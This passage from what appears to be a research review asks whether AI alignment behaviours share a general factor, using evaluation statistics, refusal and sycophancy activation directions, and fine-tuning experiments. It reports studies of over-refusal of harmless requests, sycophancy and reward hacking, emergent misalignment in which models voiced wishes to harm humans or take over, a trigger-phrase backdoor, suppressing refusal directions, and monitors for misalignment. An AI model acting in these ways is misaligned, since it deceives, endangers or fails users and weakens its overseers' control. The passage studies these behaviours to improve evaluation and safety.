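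The formula also gives the share that a plain average captures when the correlations are unequal, as long as r is their mean. This limits the congruence between the weights of OpenAI's component and a set of equal weights to at most √(.134 / .282) = .69, well below the .85 at which researchers call two factors fairly similar. (The calculation is approximate, because Jagadeesh and colleagues used ranks for the average correlation and ordinary scores for the component.) The results after removing capability also suggest that the component is uneven. The average correlation fell by about 40%, but the first component's share hardly changed, from 28.2% to 28.8%. If the component were an even general factor, its share should have fallen too.

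Some of the unevenness must be noise. If the true correlations were all .107, the first component in a sample of 13 independent models would typically explain a little over 20% of the variance, because it also picks up chance patterns. The data therefore can't rule out a weak general factor with a lot of noise, but the 28.2% can't be described as a smaller version of the 60.2%.

The evaluations most closely associated with the component include two tests of deception and tests of factual accuracy, professional medical answers, sycophancy and whether a model claims to have had real-world experiences. Most of these relate to telling the truth, so the component may be closer to an honesty axis than to alignment in general.

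Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the first component could predict how models rank on an evaluation it wasn't calculated from. They left out one evaluation at a time and calculated the component from the other 32. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at .288 on average, and at .165 after they removed the effect of capability. Both figures are above the chance range, which reaches about .10. But they account for only about 8% and less than 3% of the variance, which is too little for a developer to skip an evaluation and rely on the prediction instead.

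It makes sense to check that sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) are each a single behaviour before asking whether they belong to one general factor. In this study, the sycophancy test that Anthropic published in 2022 agreed with one that OpenAI uses internally. Two tests of whether a model notices missing information or admits uncertainty also agreed. Two tests of reward hacking did not, although EvilGenie measures it in programming and School of Reward Hacks was designed to study how it spreads to new tasks. A company that reported a single reward-hacking score would therefore rank these models differently depending on which test it used. All these comparisons are uncertain because there were only 13 models. With that many, a correlation of .60 would have a 95% confidence interval from .07 to .87.

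### Refusal: two rates or two tendencies

Refusal shows how the choice of axes affects these results. Evaluators usually measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In an invented example, model P refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while model Q refuses 70% and 10%. On these axes, P is safer because it refuses more harmful requests, and Q is more helpful because it refuses fewer harmless ones.

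Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, describes the same percentages differently. It assumes that each request gives the model an impression of danger, and that the model refuses when this impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is higher for harmful requests. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a proportion p below it. If H is the refusal rate for harmful requests and F the rate for harmless ones, then

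d′ = z(H) − z(F)  
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, c, is the model's threshold, so a lower c means a more cautious model. For P, z(.90) is 1.282 and z(.30) is −.524, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of −.38. For Q, z(.70) is .524 and z(.10) is −1.282, which gives the same d′ but a c of +.38. On these axes, the models are equally good at recognising harm and differ only in caution.

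Once we convert the refusal rates to z values, the new axes are just the old ones rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. But the two descriptions suggest different remedies. Someone looking at the refusal rates might try to teach Q about the harmful requests it misses, while someone looking at d′ and c would expect Q to behave like P if simply told to be more careful.

That expectation is testable. If the instruction changes only the threshold, Q should refuse 30% of harmless requests when it refuses 90% of harmful ones. If it still refuses only 10% of harmless requests, its d′ has risen from 1.81 to 2.56, so the instruction has changed more than the threshold. Repeating this test with many instructions and models would show whether instructions can change caution separately, which a table of refusal rates cannot show.

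The correlation between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests is a poor guide to whether the two share a cause. If discrimination (d′) and caution (c) are uncorrelated across models, the covariance of the z-transformed rates is the variance of c minus a quarter of the variance of d′. Differences in caution make the two rates rise together, while differences in discrimination push them in opposite directions. With a standard deviation of .8 for d′ and .4 for c, the two effects cancel and the refusal rates are uncorrelated. An evaluator might then conclude that the two kinds of refusal are separate dispositions, even though a single threshold affects both.

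Caution may also have contributed to the general component that Petrova and Burden found. Helpfulness is part of their rubric, but none of the 37 behaviours is specifically about refusing harmless requests. A model that refused more readily but had no better judgement would gain points for resisting harmful instructions, protecting private data and declining to deceive, and would have few chances to lose points for being too cautious. OpenAI's training experiment, which a later section describes, improved most alignment scores but also raised refusals in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. Benchmarks need tests that penalise needless caution as well as tests that reward caution, so that researchers can distinguish well-behaved models from overcautious ones.

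### Analyses that would decide

The easiest test needs no new data, because Petrova and Burden have released the scores for every scenario. Anyone can subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and recalculate the correlations. The three developers with only one model would drop out, leaving 21 models from six companies. If the average correlation stayed near .54, differences between companies could not be the explanation. If the rough estimate above is right, it would fall to about .2.

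Running each study's tests on the other study's models would separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the models. Running the 904 scenarios on OpenAI's 13 models should give a high average correlation again if the judge and the scenarios produce the high correlations, but the average should drop to near .1 if differences between companies produce them. Running the publicly available evaluations from OpenAI's list on all 24 models should give a low average if the judge and scenarios were responsible, and a high one if the companies were.

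A general factor should also predict the behaviour of models from a company whose models were not used to find it. An analyst could calculate the component from eight developers' models, score a ninth developer's models on it using half of the behaviours, and then predict their results on the other half. Predicting only how well the company's models behave overall would be of some use to a customer choosing a supplier. Predicting which of its models behave better would be stronger evidence of a general factor, because the company's general level of effort could not explain the differences between them.

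Even a strong correlation between behaviours across one company's models could arise because the company worked on several behaviours between releases. To find out whether the behaviours share a disposition, a researcher has to train one of them alone and measure the others.

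## Directions inside the network: refusal, sycophancy and honesty

At each layer, a language model turns every word or word fragment into a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Some directions in that space are associated with particular behaviours, such as flattery or refusal. Researchers can look for these directions within a single model, so differences between companies don't affect the results. They can also add a direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

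### A direction starts from a label

The usual method needs two sets of examples, one with the trait and one without. The researcher averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

w = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use this method because it is easy to interpret and steers as well as more complicated ones. They steer by replacing the activation h with h + αw, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the method for character traits and called the results persona vectors.

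The subtraction gives a direction for any two sets of text, even two random halves of the same set. So researchers check whether the direction also separates examples they did not use to calculate it. If it does, the two sets differ consistently, but the label researchers give the direction may not describe that difference.

For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) calculates a "refusal direction" from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, regardless of whether the model refused them. Suppose a network has one direction for recognising harm and another, at right angles to it, for refusing. If the model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, and both signals are equally strong, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives 1 part harm to .8 parts refusal. The resulting "refusal direction" is closer to the harm direction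 (cosine .78) than to the true refusal direction (.62). The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style.

### Axes found without naming them first

Researchers can use principal component analysis to find axes without naming them in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five sets of instructions. They used another language model to filter out the out-of-character answers and averaged the activations over the rest. They then calculated principal components separately for each model, with the characters as rows.

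The first component runs from dramatic or fantastical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary assistant persona lies almost at the consultants' end of this component, but far from either end of the next nine. The characters' loadings on the first component correlate above .92 between every pair of models. On the second component, the correlation is .89 between Qwen and Llama, but below .61 between Gemma and either of them. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama falls to .56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to theirs.

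The first component is therefore a good candidate for an axis that recurs, but how much variance it explains depends on the list of characters, which Lu and colleagues wrote with Claude's help. If the list had fewer ghosts and bards and more kinds of teacher, the characters would vary less along this axis, and another might come first. The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as calm and flippant, and again found an assistant-like first component, so the choice of characters is less likely to explain the result. They also found nearly identical components in Gemma before its assistant training. But that version was processing answers written by the assistant-trained one, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

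The steering experiments used a labelled direction called the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the characters. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component is above .71, so the two directions may be up to 45 degrees apart, yet they steer equally well. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on another identity. Keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre answers.

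A sparse autoencoder is another way to find directions without naming them first. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, called features:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is the direction of a feature, each z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than dimensions, but training keeps nearly all the z values at zero for any given text. This resembles Thurstone's simple structure, since each text should depend on only a few features. Researchers name the features afterwards, often by having a language model describe the texts that activate them.

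Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations from one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each had about 131,000 features, and just 30% of the features appeared in both. If the features were the network's own units, both autoencoders should have found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

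Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the older and smaller GPT-2. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least .7, which again allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones mostly responded to details such as punctuation and word fragments.

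Different runs found different unstable features within the same region of the space, much as two analysts might rotate factors differently, so these features were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where the autoencoders recovered the region spanned by the true features but not the individual features. They also cite work by Leask and colleagues showing that features change with the number an autoencoder is allowed to learn, so a researcher who allows more features may get different ones as well as more of them.

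A readable label doesn't show that a feature is real either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions. In 1968, Armstrong and Soelberg likewise derived plausible personality traits from random numbers.

### Refusal: one direction, several or a region

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction strongly influences refusal. Suppressing it makes models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it makes them refuse harmless ones, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) summarise in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Later studies confirm that one direction is enough to change refusal, but other directions can change it too.

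*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions also controls refusal, as long as no weight is negative. Choosing the basic directions is therefore like choosing the axes in a factor model, except that the cone limits the choice.

Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some kinds involved harmful requests, and others involved questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosines between .4 and .6. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or ability formed another. The team used a sparse autoencoder to find a core set of features common to all 11 kinds and a larger set that were each specific to one or a few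 kinds. This pattern resembles the bifactor models used in intelligence research.

But some of the overlap may come from the subtraction. For ten of the 11 directions, Joad and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from the same pool. If the averages for two kinds of refusal are A and B, and the average for the harmless prompts is C, the directions are A − C and B − C. Even if A, B and C are unrelated and equally far from the centre of the data, the directions have a cosine of .5, because both contain −C. The typical cosines of .4 to .6 between directions are therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. Using separate harmless prompts for each kind of refusal would remove this problem.

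The steering results are better evidence. Strengthening almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The team used a test set on which each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. When they steered Gemma 2 9B along the direction for requests with no definite answer, it refused 96% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′ in signal detection theory) rose only from 0 to .27, while its criterion for refusing (c) fell from 0 to −1.61, meaning it refused much more readily.

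Joad and colleagues conclude that the 11 directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. For example, one direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. However, they chose steering strengths that would make the models refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and most of the resulting rates are so close to 100% that differences between the directions are hard to see. At weaker strengths, refusals rose a little more slowly for the directions that did not concern safety. When the safety direction was suppressed, 30% to 50% of the other kinds of refusal also remained, so the single control works less well for reducing refusals than for increasing them.

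Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separate refusing from recognising harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they steered models along a direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. They also found that a model can represent a request as harmless and refuse it anyway.

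*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of .16 between the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and a d′ of 5.01 for recognising harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of .10 or less in every layer of a multilingual model. The harm signal appears in the middle layers and is similar across English and Indian languages, while the change that accompanies a refusal is strongest in the late layers. A model can therefore recognise harm equally well in two languages and still refuse more often in one of them.

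However, *HARC* (2026) reports that the angle varies from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B and is widest in the late layers. A small cosine is also less surprising than it sounds, because nearly all pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions are close to perpendicular, and two random ones typically have a cosine of about .02 in magnitude. The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues are stronger evidence that recognising harm and refusing are different, because each direction had its own effect.

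Refusal directions can also recur across very different designs. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a single rotation to map the direction from a transformer, the usual kind of language model, into Falcon-Mamba, which processes text in another way. The rotation is needed because networks have no common set of coordinates, much as psychologists rotate factors from different countries before comparing them. The rotated direction still controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba, which is a test of behaviour that high congruence between two tables of loadings does not provide.

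### Sycophancy: agreement, praise or motive

Vennemeyer and colleagues divide sycophancy into agreeing with a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, and praising the user. They compare both with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true. To exclude honest mistakes, they use only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about .99. The cosine falls to about .07 by layer 25, then rises somewhat in the last layers. The praise direction stays nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below .2. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from other families. They conclude that the three behaviours have distinct representations and that one can steer each without affecting the others.

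The split between the two kinds of agreement has another description. Suppose the activations contain one signal for whether the model agrees, with strength a, and a perpendicular signal for whether the user is right, with strength t. If the four combinations of agreeing and being right are equally common, sycophantic agreement lies along agreement minus correctness, and genuine agreement along agreement plus correctness. The cosine between them is then

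(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

This is .99 when t is 7% of a, and .07 when t is 93% of a. So the same figures would appear if the network had an agreement axis throughout and added a correctness axis in later layers. Using "sycophantic agreement" and "genuine agreement" as the axes instead amounts to rotating that pair by 45 degrees.

The main steering test can't be used to distinguish between these descriptions, because the scores started at or near their limits. Without steering, the model agreed with essentially every true claim and no false ones. Genuine agreement therefore could not rise further when the researchers strengthened sycophantic agreement, and sycophantic agreement could not fall when they suppressed genuine agreement. A single direction for agreeing would have given the same results, by making the model accept false claims in the first case and reject true ones in the second. Vennemeyer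 and colleagues report the same separation on harder benchmarks, which are a better test wherever both rates can rise or fall.

Their evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger. Steering the model towards praise did not make it accept many more false claims, and steering it towards false agreement did not add much praise.

Praise may still belong with other social forms of sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings or accepting how they frame a problem. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures praise that goes beyond what the user's work deserves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such praise in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning and only 0.3% of answers about chemistry. Given one answer with excessive praise and one without, an existing measure of social sycophancy ranked the first higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Excessive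 praise and social sycophancy may overlap because both are part of one tendency to please people in conversation, or because moral and personal questions give a model more opportunities for both. The paper treats excessive praise as a separate problem, and its own measure reached 92%.

Some researchers import their axes from human personality. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* compares a sycophancy direction with directions for the six HEXACO traits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, which is odd because people who score low on that trait are the ones who flatter to get what they want. The paper's explanation is that modesty, a part of the trait, encourages deference. These results are only cosine similarities,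 so they can't show that sycophancy is made of the other traits, and one could just as well describe extraversion as a mixture that includes sycophancy.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, went on to define three modes of sycophancy from narrower HEXACO traits: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma 2 a persona for each mode and tested it in 948 situations. From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier identified the mode from the activations every time. A classifier given only the answers was right 57.8% of the time.

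One would expect different instructions to produce perfect separation, since the network has to represent the instructions to follow them. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations written to invite each mode, and still identified 96.7% correctly. But the situations also differ in their text, so the activations would probably have separated two modes or five if the researchers had written situations for them. The result shows that the network distinguishes the three categories it was given, but not whether three is the right number.

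Adding a mode's directions to a neutral run reproduced between 40% and 98% of the change that the mode's persona caused. Removing them from a run with the persona changed the output by less than 7%. So these directions are enough to produce much of the behaviour, but the network can produce it without them. All three modes share a strong sycophancy direction and differ only in weaker ones.

### Does less sycophancy mean more refusal?

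A model that is less eager to please might also refuse harmful requests more often. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this with three Qwen3.5 models in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same requests. Then they trained the models on sycophantic answers while adding this feature to the activations. Because the feature already supplied some of the sycophancy, the models had less of it to learn. They removed the feature before testing.

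On plain requests, sycophancy and refusal can change almost independently. In the largest model, the rate of sycophantic answers was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary training on the same examples, while the rate of refusing harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher, or about five more refusals out of 296. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43.0 points lower, but refusals were also 7.1 points lower.

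Wang and colleagues then added a line to the same requests that put pressure on the model, such as an appeal to trust or a threat of disappointment. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had reduced the largest model's refusals under pressure by 27.7 points, and adding the feature during training restored 26.4 of those points. Sycophancy and refusal might therefore look like one axis in a benchmark of pressured requests, even though a benchmark of plain requests would show little connection between them.

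The experiment has some weaknesses. Random features sometimes produced the same small gains in direct refusal as the chosen feature, and at high strengths in the largest model they reduced sycophancy just as much. One-seventh of the examples used to find the feature were harmful requests, so the feature may have included some refusal from the start. The training settings behind some of the recoveries were also exploratory.

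### Exploitation and deception

Researchers have found directions that separate true statements from false ones, but a model can represent the truth without telling it. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. One study tested whether deception goes together with other antisocial behaviour.

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer 140 questionnaire items as a manipulative person and as a kind one. They chose three sparse autoencoder features that differed strongly between the two sets of answers, with labels such as "manipulation and control". Strengthening all three raised the model's average score on 12 everyday scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale where 5 is the most antisocial. For example, its score for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4. Its scores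 on the two deception items, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1.

The model also played a game in which it could lie to a trusting partner about which option paid more. Its choices were the same with and without steering. Berg and Lulla suggest that deception may depend on a separate mechanism, perhaps one that safety training has specifically protected.

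The game is weak evidence for this because it was probably insensitive. The model's choices in it didn't change even when the researchers told the model to be deeply Machiavellian, although that instruction raised the average score on the scenarios to 4.83. The two deception items are more informative. Twelve items averaging 4.83 add up to 58, and the other ten can contribute at most 50, so the deception items must have averaged at least 4 under the instruction. Their scores could therefore change, but steering along the three features did not change them.

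Even so, two items are very few, and the result depends on what counts as deception. Berg and Lulla classed allowing a misunderstanding to continue because it is beneficial as exploitation, and its score rose from 2.0 to 3.6. Steering also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they classed as a moral dilemma. If they had grouped these with the deception items, they would have reported that deception rose.

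They also tried three features chosen by searching for labels such as "narcissistic". These raised the model's score on a questionnaire about dark traits from 2.56 to 2.96 but left its score on the scenarios almost unchanged, at 1.33. So a feature's label can match how the model describes itself without matching how it behaves.

### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can't determine a steering direction uniquely. For example, suppose a network has three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and its formality depends only on 2h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) or (0, 2, 0) to the activations raises this sum by 2, so all three have the same effect on formality. Yet the cosine between the first two directions is only .20, and the third is perpendicular to the first.

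In a real network, adding a small vector v to the activations changes the outputs by approximately Jv, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many equivalent directions.

The existence of such a v₀ is less certain than the proof suggests. A typical network has about 4,000 activations and 50,000 outputs, so it is mathematically possible that every direction affects the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect that many directions have no effect, because outputs vary in relatively few ways, but they did not measure J. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a part that makes no difference on one prompt may matter on another. Near-equivalence over a limited set of prompts is therefore more plausible than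 exact equivalence on all prompts.

To test the idea, they calculated directions for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared steering along each direction with steering along the same direction plus a random perpendicular one. Trait scores differed by an average of .08 standard deviations for Qwen and .10 for Llama, which is negligible. They take this as evidence that the directions are equivalent.

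But steering with the random perpendicular direction alone gave trait scores that were 95.9% to 100.6% of those for the real direction. Under the paper's approximation, the effects of directions add up. Adding the random direction to the real one made no difference, so the random direction's effect must be about zero. It produced about the same scores alone as the real direction did, so the real direction's effect must be about zero too. The most likely explanation is that steering hardly changed the trait scores, and the three versions looked equivalent because they all scored about the same as unsteered text would.

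Other figures support this reading. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected the two versions of steering to give highly correlated scores across prompts, but the correlations ranged from .02 to .41. They scored the traits by counting marker words and measuring features such as sentence length, which may miss changes in tone. Before comparing two directions, a researcher should confirm that at least one changes the behaviour.

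Experiments in which steering clearly worked give their conclusion better support. Lu and colleagues got equal results from two versions of the assistant direction that may be up to 45 degrees apart. Steering along any of a cone of directions changes refusal, as does steering along nearly all of the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues calculated. Many directions should work when a researcher measures only one behaviour, because a single refusal rate puts one condition on a direction in 4,096 dimensions and leaves 4,095 free. Measuring more behaviours narrows the choice, because two directions with the same effect on refusal may differ in their effects on tone or accuracy.

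Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that would make a direction unique. One is that the underlying traits are independent and not normally distributed, the same condition that lets varimax find the true factors. Another is that only a few activations matter. Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption, but their features still vary between runs, so in practice the assumption doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

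### What separate steering proves

If a researcher can increase flattery without changing refusal, and refusal without changing flattery, the two behaviours can't depend on a single mechanism that always changes both. Vennemeyer and colleagues make this argument about different kinds of sycophancy, and it is sound wherever both behaviours have room to change. It shows that there are at least two dimensions, but it doesn't establish where the axes lie.

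Suppose direction w₁ raises flattery by one point without changing refusal, and w₂ raises refusal by one point without changing flattery. Adding w₁ + w₂ raises both by one point, which increases a general tendency to play safe but leaves the difference between flattery and refusal unchanged. Adding w₁ − w₂ changes the difference but not the general tendency. So if flattery and refusal can be steered separately, the general tendency and the difference can be too, at least when the effects are additive. An evaluator who had started with those two axes would have run the same kind of experiment and reported the same success.

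How separately two behaviours can be steered is also a matter of degree. If their directions have a cosine of .99, the part of one that is independent of the other has only 14% of the full length, so a researcher who wants to steer with that part alone has to make it about seven times as strong to restore the length. Strong steering can damage the model's answers. When Berg and Lulla strengthened five features instead of three, the model failed to give a valid answer to nine of the 12 scenarios. A developer may therefore be unable to steer two behaviours separately in practice, even if it is possible in principle.

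Some evidence favours one pair of axes over its rotations. Harm recognition appears in earlier layers than refusal, and steering refusal leaves the judgement of harm unchanged. Separate axes for judging harm and deciding to refuse fit that sequence, whereas an axis that mixed the two would not match any single stage of it. No comparable sequence has been found yet for sycophancy. Sycophantic and genuine agreement become distinguishable only in later layers, but an added signal for correctness would explain that equally well.

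A researcher could also check whether changes that nobody designed around an axis still follow it, as Gray did with drugs and anxiety. If training a model on many different tasks repeatedly moved its activations along the flattery direction but not the refusal direction, flattery would be a better candidate for an axis than any mixture of flattery and refusal.

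## Training experiments: which behaviours move together

Psychologists can seldom change one trait in a person and see whether the others change too. Drugs, brain damage and genes provide some evidence of this kind, but none of these targets a single trait. AI researchers can copy a model, train the copy to behave differently in one respect, and give both versions the same tests. Both versions have the same developer, size and earlier training, so these factors can't explain any difference in the results.

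Biologists run similar experiments on animals. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a 1982 experiment on the long-tailed widowbird. Long-tailed males might attract more females because of their tails, or because healthy males grow longer tails. The experimenter cut feathers from some males and glued them onto others. Males with lengthened tails mated more, but males with shortened tails held their territories for just as long. So tail length affected mating, but there was no sign that it affected how males defended their territory.

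To compare the earlier descriptions of flattery and refusal, an evaluator could train a model to stop praising poor essays, then check whether it also agrees with fewer mistaken claims and refuses fewer requests for crime stories.

### How training changes behaviour that nobody rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each request, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Answers also have features that the grader ignores, and these can become more or less common too. Soubki and colleagues show that the average level of any trait changes in one training step by

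ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov and E are the covariance and average over the model's answers. The second term is zero for traits that depend only on the text, because the same text always has the same s. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it for traits under natural selection.

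Suppose half of a model's answers to a request flatter the user. A grader that scores only accuracy approves 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others. If a training step makes approved answers 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.8 times as likely, the share of flattering answers becomes 0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.52. If the two approval rates were reversed, the share would fall to 0.48. Rewarding accuracy can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on which answers the model was already giving.

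Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward stayed the same, but a trait it ignored became more common when correlated with good answers and less common when correlated with bad ones. They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which the user suggests an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time. With four options, a model that can't do the arithmetic does better by following the suggestions than by guessing if they are right more than a quarter of the time.

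The equation closely matched the measured changes in how often the model followed wrong suggestions, but it had to, apart from sampling error, because ω comes from comparing the model before and after each step. ω records which answers became more likely but doesn't explain why training on one set of questions changed the answers to another.

### Narrow bad training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. The models sometimes still behaved well.

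The effect of training depends heavily on the content of the examples. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on advice from an "evil" character and others on incorrect advice. The evil character's advice made both models much more malicious. The incorrect advice left their misalignment scores near zero but lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. Su and colleagues conclude that training can change a model's lasting character, an unobserved variable that influences behaviour across many tasks.

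Their comparison makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. The evil examples contained open malice, and the judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a model that had only learned to write malicious sentences would also have scored higher. Models trained on one of three topics (health, careers and car maintenance) also showed the trait on the others, which is better evidence. An increase in sycophancy after training on malice would be more convincing still, since a general disposition should affect behaviours that the examples didn't contain.

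They also trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. These models showed the trait strongly after the trigger and hardly at all without it. A model can therefore have two positions on the same axis, and an evaluator who never uses the trigger will see only one.

Bad behaviours may also appear at different times during training. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study that tested Qwen2.5 7B at every checkpoint, found that training on harmful medical data increased hallucination (making up facts) early, well before malicious behaviour appeared. This is some evidence against the idea that a single disposition causes both, but it doesn't refute it, because the same underlying change might produce invented facts when it is small and malice only when it is large.

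### One direction or several

If different bad datasets had the same effect inside a network, that would suggest a common cause. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for such a cause in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before training, they calculated activation directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then trained the models on four datasets, consisting of insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary maths problems, and measured how far each model's average activations moved along each direction.

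A single principal component accounted for 78.6% of the variance in these movements. Harmlessness and helpfulness fall along this component while power-seeking rises. The seven directions overlap, which could have inflated the figure, but a dominant component remained after Nghiem and colleagues corrected for this. Leaving out any one dataset also hardly changed the component's direction, with cosines of at least .98.

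In Llama and Gemma, training on the maths problems moved the models in almost the same direction as training on the bad medical advice, but less far. Part of this component, which one might call a misalignment axis, may therefore reflect how further training of any kind weakens what a model learned earlier. The distance a model moves along it also does not reliably indicate bad behaviour. Two Llama runs moved about equally far, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time.

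The other dimensions contain some of the missing information. A monitor that used all seven positions missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints on three new datasets and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. So the datasets share most of their internal effect, but a developer who tracked only the shared part would overlook differences that matter for safety.

Other research links the shared effect to characters. OpenAI researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment, and called it the toxic persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Later OpenAI work found features for helpful, advice-giving assistants. Training on bad advice suppresses these features, and reactivating them restored good behaviour. Toxic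 and helpful personas could be two ends of one axis or two separate dispositions. Strengthening one feature at a time and measuring the other would help show which.

### Good training that spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour also spreads. They trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded the fifteen beneficial traits. The average score on seven of these traits rose from .406 to .607. Scores improved on 44 of the 53 independent tests, and the mean gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

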